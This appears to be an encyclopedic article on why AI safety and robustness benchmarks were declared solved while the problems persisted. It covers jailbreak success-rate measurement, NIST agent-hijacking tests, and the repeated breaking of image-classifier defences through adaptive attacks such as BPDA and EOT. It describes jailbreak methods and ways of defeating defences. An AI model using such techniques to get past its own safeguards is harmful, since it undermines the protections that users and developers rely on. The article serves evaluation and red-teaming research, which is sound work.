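# Safety and Robustness Benchmarks Declared Solved While the Underlying Problem Persisted

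## What a safety benchmark measures and when it counts as solved

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A safety benchmark tests a property related to harm, such as whether an image classifier still recognises a road sign after someone has slightly altered the picture, or whether a chatbot refuses to help with a crime. Developers cite the scores when they release a model, and researchers cite them as evidence that a proposed protective measure works. Between 2015 and 2026, a number of these scores reached or neared their target, but later work showed that the underlying problem remained. How that can happen depends on how the score is produced and what people mean by "solved".

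Safety scores, unlike ability scores, may get worse as models become more capable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, points out that a more capable model can do harm that a weaker one cannot. GPT-5 can produce harmful output, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. A model can therefore score well on safety because it holds back from doing harm or because it is unable to do it.

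### From a property to a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim that the score supports. In GSM8K, a mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric counts answers that exactly match the correct one.

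A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer has forbidden. To test a model against jailbreaks, testers collect harmful requests, rewrite each one with an attack method and send it to the model. A judge, which may be a person, a word filter or another language model, then marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals the attacker reaches. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that published rates are usually shares of goals. If a tester sends one request 50 times and gets one harmful answer, the request may count as a full success.

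The choice of judge alone can move an attack's measured success rate across most of its range. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three openly available models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a filter that counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but in only 2.7% according to a language model that also graded how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read the final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Nobody had checked the stricter judge against human labels, so 2.7% can't be assumed to be the true rate either, but the 96% clearly includes many responses that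 gave no harmful help.

Judge errors can also create a difference between two systems where none exists. If α is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

> (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers break half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The reported attack success rates can still be 60% and 46%. The judge produces the higher rate if it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, and the lower rate if it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones.

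No settled standard governs these choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance in January 2026, and the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

Any test that involves an attacker also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker without limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A common limit for images is a maximum amount, ε, by which the attacker may change the value of any pixel. The paper also recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and that the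 defender keeps secret only things that are easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle.

### Averages and worst cases

Most test scores are averages over sampled items. If a spam filter sorts 990 of 1,000 sampled messages correctly, its accuracy is 99%, and another sample from the same source would give roughly the same figure. An attacker, however, searches for a message that gets through. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but someone who searches for one deliberately may find it.

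For classifiers, the worst-case counterpart of accuracy is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under the worst change the threat model allows. Write f for the classifier, x for an input with correct label y, and Δ for the set of permitted changes d. Then

> robust accuracy = E [ min over d in Δ of 1{f(x + d) = y} ].

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the classifier gives the right label and 0 otherwise. Its minimum over Δ is 1 if the classifier is right under every permitted change and 0 if any permitted change causes an error. E averages this minimum over inputs and their labels. Carlini and colleagues express the same idea as an expected worst-case loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a right label, the expected worst-case loss and robust accuracy add up to 1.

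Researchers usually cannot compute the minimum. A small 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and even if each could only rise by ε, fall by ε or stay the same, there would be more than 10^1,465 variants to try. Researchers therefore run an attack, a procedure that picks one permitted change for each input. For every input, the minimum over all permitted changes is at most the value at the change the attack picked. The same is true of the averages, so accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

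If a classifier labels 100 test images correctly and attack A finds changes to 30 of them that fool it, its accuracy under that attack is 70%. Attack B fools it on 40, including 10 of the same images. Together, the attacks fool it on 60 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%, even though its accuracy under each attack alone is at least 60%. Further attacks can lower this upper bound but not raise it. Only a mathematical proof can establish a lower bound, and Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs generally cover only a specific set of examples.

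A defence's test score is an upper limit on its robustness, and how close that limit is to the true value depends on the attack. Testers fix a static, or non-adaptive, attack in advance and reuse it unchanged against every defence. They design or optimise an adaptive attack against the particular defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences.

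NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a US government test, gives an idea of the size of the effect. It tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST staff then developed new attacks for that model with the UK AI Security Institute and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

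### What repeated tries do to a score of zero

Suppose a developer tests a defence against jailbreaks on a fixed list of 1,000 attack prompts, and the defence blocks every one. The attack success rate is 0%. An attacker then writes a prompt that isn't on the list and that works on 1% of tries. The chance that it fails 200 times running is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is

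> 1 − (0.99)^200 ≈ 87%.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the 1% stays the same. This is plausible when the model draws its answers partly at random and each try opens a new conversation. It does not hold if the developer suspends the account after ten refusals, which lowers the attacker's chance of success, or if the attacker learns from each refusal, which raises it.

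The clean result on 1,000 prompts can't rule out such an attack, because a fixed list isn't a random sample of future attacks and the attacker chooses which one to repeat. Even if the list were a random sample of everything attackers send, zero successes would only put the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At 0.3% per try, an attacker who tried 200 times would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

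A model also resists some requests better than others, which affects how often repeated attacks succeed. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but after 200 tries per request the attacker has succeeded on only about 49% of requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume independent tries only within each request, estimate how the chance of success varies across requests, and extrapolate to more tries. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was weaker than another on a single try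 but stronger by the fifteenth.

When NIST repeated five kinds of agent attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the chance of success had been 57% in every scenario, at least one of 25 independent tries would have succeeded practically every time, so the attacks must have failed on nearly every try in some scenarios.

Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, without using any attack. When they made each request once, the model gave no answer that any of their judges counted as a success. When they made each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, their stricter judge counted at least one success for half the requests. The 50% is rough, because some of the responses were incoherent and picking the best of 100 gives a judge more chances to err, but the zero on a single try was still a poor guide to what a user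 could get by asking repeatedly.

Two attack success rates are comparable only if both attacks get the same number of tries at each request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which varying the model's sampling settings scored 89% and appending an optimised string of characters to the request scored 31%. The first attack was counted as successful on a request if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second was judged on one response per request.

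### Saturation, construct validity and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. If they are tied but not close to that score, at 40% for example, the benchmark has stagnated.

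Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They call the result R and compute an index, exp(−R²), which equals 1 for a complete tie. With 1,000 items and scores of 96% and 94%, the index is about 0.88, which they class as high. It is that high because they calculate the uncertainty from the square root of the number of items. Using all 1,000 items would give an index of about 0.01. They found 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks highly saturated, but the order of the benchmarks is more trustworthy than the count. They add that saturation means a task is solved only if the benchmark was valid.

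A safety benchmark needs construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate its absence with an extreme example, defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The score would be exact but would not measure safety. Real cases are less obvious. In a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, they found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged only one of the ten prompts on political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine loses points for safety without having done anything clearly forbidden.

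Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it their target. If a developer trains a model to refuse 1,000 known prompts, its refusal rate on them will rise, but that rate will become a less reliable guide to how the model handles other prompts. Yu and colleagues think safety benchmarks invite this problem by relying on fixed metrics. The evidence from Akhtar and colleagues is suggestive at best. Older benchmarks in their sample were more saturated, as one would expect if developers keep optimising against them, but the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping test items private made no visible difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did this.

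### What people mean by "solved"

Claims that a safety problem is solved vary widely in how definite they are. The most definite is an author's explicit claim of robustness, for example that a defence keeps its accuracy against all input changes up to a given size. Such a claim names a property and usually a threat model, so a later experiment can directly contradict it.

Reporting a near-zero attack success rate or a near-perfect score is a weaker claim than declaring the problem solved. The result may remain correct for the items tested even after someone has broken the system by other means, but later work can overturn the inference that the system is safe or robust. Some papers state this inference, while others leave it to readers.

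Press reports that a problem is solved are even weaker evidence of what researchers claimed, because a headline has little room for the threat model or the number of attempts. They do show how the public understood a result, which matters if buyers or regulators acted on it.

The weakest grade is silent abandonment, when developers stop reporting a test on which everyone does well. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes, for example, that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on two tests of ability, the general-knowledge exam MMLU and the mathematics set MATH-500. It also cautions that a developer may drop a test because of its cost or for marketing reasons. A missing score is therefore weak evidence that a test is saturated, and no evidence that anyone thinks the underlying problem has been solved.

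### When a later failure counts against the claim

For a benchmark to count as declared solved while its problem persisted, someone must have made a claim, strong or weak, that the problem was solved, based on a particular metric. Later evidence must then show a failure in the same property. The original claim must also have covered that kind of failure, since failure on a new, harder problem doesn't refute a solution to the old one.

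Carlini and colleagues apply the last condition strictly. Suppose a paper claims that its defence is robust to changes of a certain overall size, measured as a distance across the whole image. An attack that obeys a different limit, such as one on the shift in each pixel, is useful research but "is not a break of the defense". In the example of the 1,000 blocked prompts, a newly worded prompt from an ordinary user would count against a claim that the defence stops jailbreaks. An attack by someone who can edit the model's internal parameters would not, unless the developer had also promised protection against that.

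Many claims are less precise than this. A paper's title may contain "robust" or "truthful" when the paper tests only a narrow part of what the word covers. Later evidence of failures in the untested part then counts against the broad claim but not against the narrow result.

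## Image-classifier defences that hid their gradients

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) shows two nearly identical photographs of a car. A neural network labels the original a car and the altered copy a cat. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers published dozens of defences against such inputs, and many reported high accuracy under attack. Other researchers who re-examined these defences repeatedly found that they had only disabled the attack used in the test, and that a different search still found altered images that fooled the classifier.

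### How a gradient attack finds an adversarial example

An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Its developers train it by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker instead adjusts the image to increase the loss.

The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, moves every value by the full permitted amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

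> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇L the gradient with respect to the image.

Changes too small to notice can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker raises each value with a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers each value with a negative weight by 0.03, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92, although each value has moved by only 3% of its range. One early explanation of adversarial examples was that neural networks, though more complicated, behave much like weighted sums.

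Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

> xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

Proj pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. An attacker can compute the gradient exactly in a white-box setting, where they know the network's design and parameters. In a black-box setting, they can only query the network or study a substitute. A substitute is often enough, because an image that fools one network frequently fools another.

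Researchers measure the size of a change to an image as the number of altered pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance between the two images (L2) or the largest change to any single value (L∞). Changes that are small by any of these measures can fool undefended networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel could make Inception v3, a standard network for large photographs, give an image any label the attacker chose.

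### Defensive distillation

The defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015 changes how a network is trained. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, converts its raw scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the raw score of class i, also called a logit, the probability is

> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it pushes the probabilities closer together. To apply the defence, a developer trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. For a badly written 7, they might be 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". The developer then trains a second network of the same design on these probabilities, again at the high temperature, and sets T back to 1 when using it.

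Papernot and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They took 100 images from each set and tried to make the network misclassify every image as each of the nine other classes, giving up on a target after altering 112 values. At a temperature of 100, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

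The researchers credited smaller gradients for the distilled networks' resistance to attack. They reasoned that attacks are easy when a small change to the input changes the output a lot, so a network with tiny gradients should resist them. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with it. The researchers described their theoretical analysis as an initial step but concluded that distilled networks were more suitable for security-sensitive uses.

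Carlini and Wagner found a different reason for the tiny gradients. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. In their MNIST experiment, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When the network is used, the temperature is set back to 1, so the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1.

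With two classes, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.0066 if the logits differ by 5, but multiplying the logits by 100 makes them differ by 500, and the factor falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The usual 32-bit format can't hold a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero and the attack has no direction to move in. But the multiplication doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so the boundary between the classes and the distance from an image to the nearest error stay the same.

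Carlini and Wagner (2016) published the first break in July 2016, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified a standard attack by shrinking the logits again before computing the gradient and making two other minor changes. The attack made the network assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a class they chose, and it altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. That is about 37 of 784 pixels, well within the original limit of 112, so the result contradicts the robustness claim even under the limit originally used.

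Their longer paper, which appeared at a security conference in 2017, introduced one attack for each of the three distance measures. The attacks work on the logits directly and so avoid the saturated softmax. They look for a small change that also minimises

> max(highest logit of any other class − logit of the target class, −κ)

where κ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. All three found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Distillation did make the required changes somewhat larger. For a randomly chosen target class, the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, which Carlini and Wagner considered a marginal gain.

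They also repeated the temperature experiment. With the old attack, success fell as the temperature rose, as Papernot's team had reported. With the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example was −0.05, practically zero. In a further test that did not use the distilled network's gradient, they built high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on the distilled one. The success rate reached 100% at κ = 40, although transfer between two ordinary networks needed only κ = 20.

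Papernot and McDaniel had argued in a follow-up paper in July 2016 that the method also held when an attacker could change every pixel slightly. Carlini and Wagner partly agreed. The fast gradient sign method failed on distilled networks even after they had shrunk the logits, and they wrote that they couldn't explain why. But their own attack under the same L∞ measure succeeded every time. Papernot and co-workers later revised distillation to address its numerical instabilities, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the revision as an attempt to get around the masked gradients.

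### A stalled attack with a single pixel

Rounding can hide a gradient even more simply. Suppose a classifier takes one pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1, computes the score s(x) = x − 0.45, and labels the pixel "light" if the score is positive and "dark" otherwise. A pixel with x = 0.42 is correctly labelled "dark", and the attacker may change x by up to 0.05. Without rounding, the derivative of s is 1, so an attack that follows the gradient in steps of 0.02 raises x to 0.44 and then to 0.46, where the score is 0.01 and the classifier wrongly labels the pixel "light".

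Now the developer adds a defence that rounds x to the nearest tenth before classifying it. Call the rounding r. By the chain rule, the derivative of the new score is

> s′(r(x)) · r′(x) = 1 · 0 = 0

except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Every x between 0.35 and 0.45 rounds to 0.4 and gets a score of −0.05. At 0.42 the attack computes a derivative of zero, takes a step of length zero and never leaves. The tester records a correct answer and an accuracy under attack of 100%.

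But the attacker can still change the pixel to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 and scores 0.05, so the classifier labels it "light". The rounding has not moved the boundary between the two answers, so robust accuracy on this pixel is 0% with or without the defence.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the score with it but take the derivative as if r(x) were x. The derivative is then 1 again. The attack moves to 0.44, where the score is still −0.05, and then to 0.46, where it succeeds.

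### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that this had become a common pattern. Researchers already used "gradient masking" for any defence that leaves an attacker without useful gradients. The paper used "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design causes this, whether or not its developers intend it. It distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients and developed or adapted an attack technique for each.

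*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. An attacker can get around them with the trick from the one-pixel example, which the researchers call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output and substitutes a similar smooth function only when computing the gradient. If a defence cleans up an image and returns something close to the original, the substitute can be the identity function, which leaves the image unchanged. When the researchers used the smooth function for the output as well, the attack was far weaker or failed.

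*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that use fresh randomness for each input, for example by resizing the image at random. A gradient from one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Suppose the loss has a slope of +3 in half the draws and −1 in the other half. A single draw sends the attacker the wrong way half the time, but the average slope is +1. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradient over many draws t of the random transformation:

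> ∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defence passes the image through a long loop of computations, each using the output of the one before. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps, so a hundred slopes of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰ and a hundred slopes of 2 give about 10³⁰, neither of which is usable. The attacker can avoid this problem with a change of variables. If the defence g moves any image towards a set of "natural" images, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that g leaves unchanged. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can search over z without differentiating through the loop.

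The paper also gives four warning signs, though it doesn't assign them to particular kinds. Something is wrong if a single-step attack does better than one with many steps, because the longer attack should be at least as strong. The same is true if a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, since the white-box attacker knows more. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it could replace the image entirely. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. In the one-pixel example, a fifth of the permitted range produces an error, so ten random guesses would find one about 89% of the time. Every gradient-masking defence the researchers knew of showed at least one of these signs, but they warned that the list might not catch every case.

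### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, while staying within the threat model each paper had set.

| Method | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
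|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
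| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on adversarial examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples made on an earlier network | None found | 15% |

The figures come from different data sets and limits, so they are not a ranking of the methods. Where developers also combined a defence with adversarial training, the figure is for the defence alone.

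Thermometer encoding is similar to the rounding example. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slight change in brightness usually leaves the encoding unchanged. Its developers built a special attack for this format and reported 50% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10 with the encoding alone. BPDA reduced that to 0%. Their own results for the version with adversarial training already showed one of the warning signs, since attack images made for another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%.

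The team that proposed random resizing had considered an attack over many random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye's team averaged over random draws and cut the defended network's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

Defense-GAN, which claimed robustness only on MNIST, uses a generator, a network that produces realistic images, and classifies the generated image closest to the input. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect search for the closest image would have returned these unchanged, and the defence would have misclassified them. Defense-GAN partly held up because its actual search is imperfect and returned different images. BPDA still succeeded against it 45% of the time.

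The developers' replies are recorded mainly in footnotes citing private correspondence. The team behind local intrinsic dimensionality said they had not meant it as a defence, although their paper argued that it was hard to evade and included an attempt to evade it. Without it, the count would be six of eight. The input transformations' developers suggested in correspondence that the method that rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones may be stronger when the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works, which is a narrower claim than white-box robustness.

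### What survived: adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't try to obstruct the attacker's search. At each training step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the training images and adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly. In the version by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, which Athalye and colleagues tested, the goal is to find parameters θ that solve

> min over θ of E [ max over d in Δ of L(x + d, y; θ) ]

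where Δ is again the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move, and the outer minimum is the developer's response to it. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, as it does in testing.

On CIFAR-10, when an attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range, the network kept 47% accuracy, whereas a standard network falls to about zero. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims in the original paper, which had already reported tests for all the warning signs. They also failed to refute the cascade variant's much weaker claim of 16% accuracy at half the 3% limit, where ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70%.

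The 47% was real progress, but the network still got more than half the images wrong. Training a network against changes that are small by one measure of distance also gives it only limited protection against changes that are small by another. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in tests but notes that it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, but the proof typically covers only the smallest of the changes that people fail to notice.

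The effectiveness of adversarial training also depends on the strength of the attack used in it. "Thermometer Encoding" reported 80% accuracy for a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the training used the paper's own, comparatively weak attack. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

### The advice of 2019

The next year, Carlini and colleagues published their guidance on testing defences. The group included people who had built defences as well as people who had broken them. Nicolas Papernot had developed defensive distillation, Ian Goodfellow had helped develop thermometer encoding, and Mądry had worked on adversarial training.

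Their central recommendation is that developers who have finished a defence should try as hard as they can to show that it does not work. Developers should ask why the defence might stop existing attacks from working properly, then change the attacks accordingly.

The group also advised against tests in which the attacker doesn't know that a defence exists. Carlini and Wagner had run such tests in a 2017 study in which they evaded all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. They had used these tests to show that some detectors failed even against an uninformed attacker. They now regretted not saying so clearly, and asked others not to cite the study to justify such tests.

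One objection to this line of research is that real attackers are not limited to tiny pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues agree, and say that robustness to such changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defend the tests because the limit is precise enough to check, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

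Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether testing had improved. By their count, the share of defence papers that used adaptive attacks had grown from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each based on a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. They circumvented every one. All but one of the developer teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

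The table gives six of the results, all on CIFAR-10. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range, except against ensemble diversity, where the limit was 1%.

| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
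| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

The smaller falls in accuracy don't necessarily mean that a defence works. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images, added almost nothing to a network that already had 42.5% accuracy under attack. ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image, seems to have had some effect. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked its underlying network without the reconstruction step, they could not push accuracy below 10%, even though the network had not been trained on adversarial examples. They stressed that some of the ideas might still have merit, but that showing this would take a stronger test.

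Some of the failures closely resembled earlier ones. One defence replaced the usual training loss, and its logits were abnormal, with the highest near 0 and the others near −200. This reminded Tramèr's team of defensive distillation, an earlier defence. Dividing the logits by a constant only reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, but an attack aimed directly at the quantity the classifier used for its decision reduced it to below 0.5%.

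k-Winners-Take-All was designed to break the gradient. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps with tiny changes to the image. The main evidence that it resisted attackers who do not use its gradient came from attacks transferred from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using the slope averaged over 20,000 random points near each image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to almost nothing. The same network design keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding k-Winners-Take-All made it less robust.

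The ensemble diversity defence has several networks vote, after training them to disagree in their less likely answers. The re-test began with the same attack the developers had used, PGD, which they had run for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three repetitions from different starting points brought it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack brought it to zero.

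### Why the advice did not prevent a repeat

Timing partly explains this, because several of the thirteen papers were written before the 2019 guidance or at about the same time. But five date from 2020, and Athalye and colleagues had already called for adaptive attacks in 2018. Some teams didn't follow the advice at all. Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all the papers included an adaptive test, but their case descriptions mention three without an explicit one.

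A more important reason is that it is easier to tell developers to adapt their attacks than to explain how. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers, including some by members of their own team, contributed to the problem by presenting only the attack that finally worked, without the failed attempts and reasoning that led to it. Other researchers then reused the finished attack unchanged on defences it did not fit, which effectively made it a static attack.

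The evaluation of ME-Net, for example, was careful and included BPDA, the technique for shattered gradients. But the defence was also randomised, and the evaluation did not average the gradient over that randomness. An attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random draws reduced the accuracy of the version without adversarial training from 35% to 15%.

Researchers also misread signs that their evaluations were flawed. The paper proposing error-correcting codes, a defence that combines the yes-or-no answers of several networks, reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by half its range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same uniform grey square. A classifier has to give all those squares the same label, so its accuracy can't exceed 10% with ten equally common classes. The paper nevertheless cited the fall in accuracy at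 large changes as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. The impossibly high accuracy was caused by a numerically unstable series of logarithms in the code.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks because its developers seemed to have done everything right. One version of the defence classifies an image, then uses a detector for the predicted class to check whether the image looks genuine. An attacker therefore has to fool only that one detector. The developers tested the defence with a sensible attack that had slightly the wrong objective. It tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, which used up part of the permitted change to the image for no benefit. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

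Errors of this kind are hard to notice because a bug in the attack makes the defence look stronger, so developers testing their own defence have no reason to search for it. In most machine-learning experiments, by contrast, a bug makes the result worse and the researcher goes looking for it. Peer reviewers didn't catch the errors either, since all thirteen papers had passed review.

Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that would have broken all thirteen defences, although the techniques they used were all well known. They concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. Withstanding even a strong standard set of attacks, such as the AutoAttack set used by the RobustBench leaderboard, is therefore limited evidence of robustness. The same difficulty arose in a 2025 re-test of twelve language-model defences.

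## Leaderboards for robustness to small image changes

The developers of the thirteen defences that failed in 2020 had all designed their own tests. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that anyone could run on an image classifier without tuning the test. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for every new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack corrected many inflated scores, but it did not settle whether resistance to small pixel changes, even when researchers measure it properly, amounts to robustness.

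### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks one after another, each only on the images the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

The first two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD's result depends heavily on the step size, and a tester who picks a bad one will overestimate the defence. Croce and Hein's versions start with steps of twice the permitted change and check progress at set points, the first after 22 of 100 steps. They halve the step size and return to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

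The first attack uses the ordinary loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network's logits are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. The second therefore uses a loss that doesn't depend on their scale. In its basic form, it is

> −(logit of the correct class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

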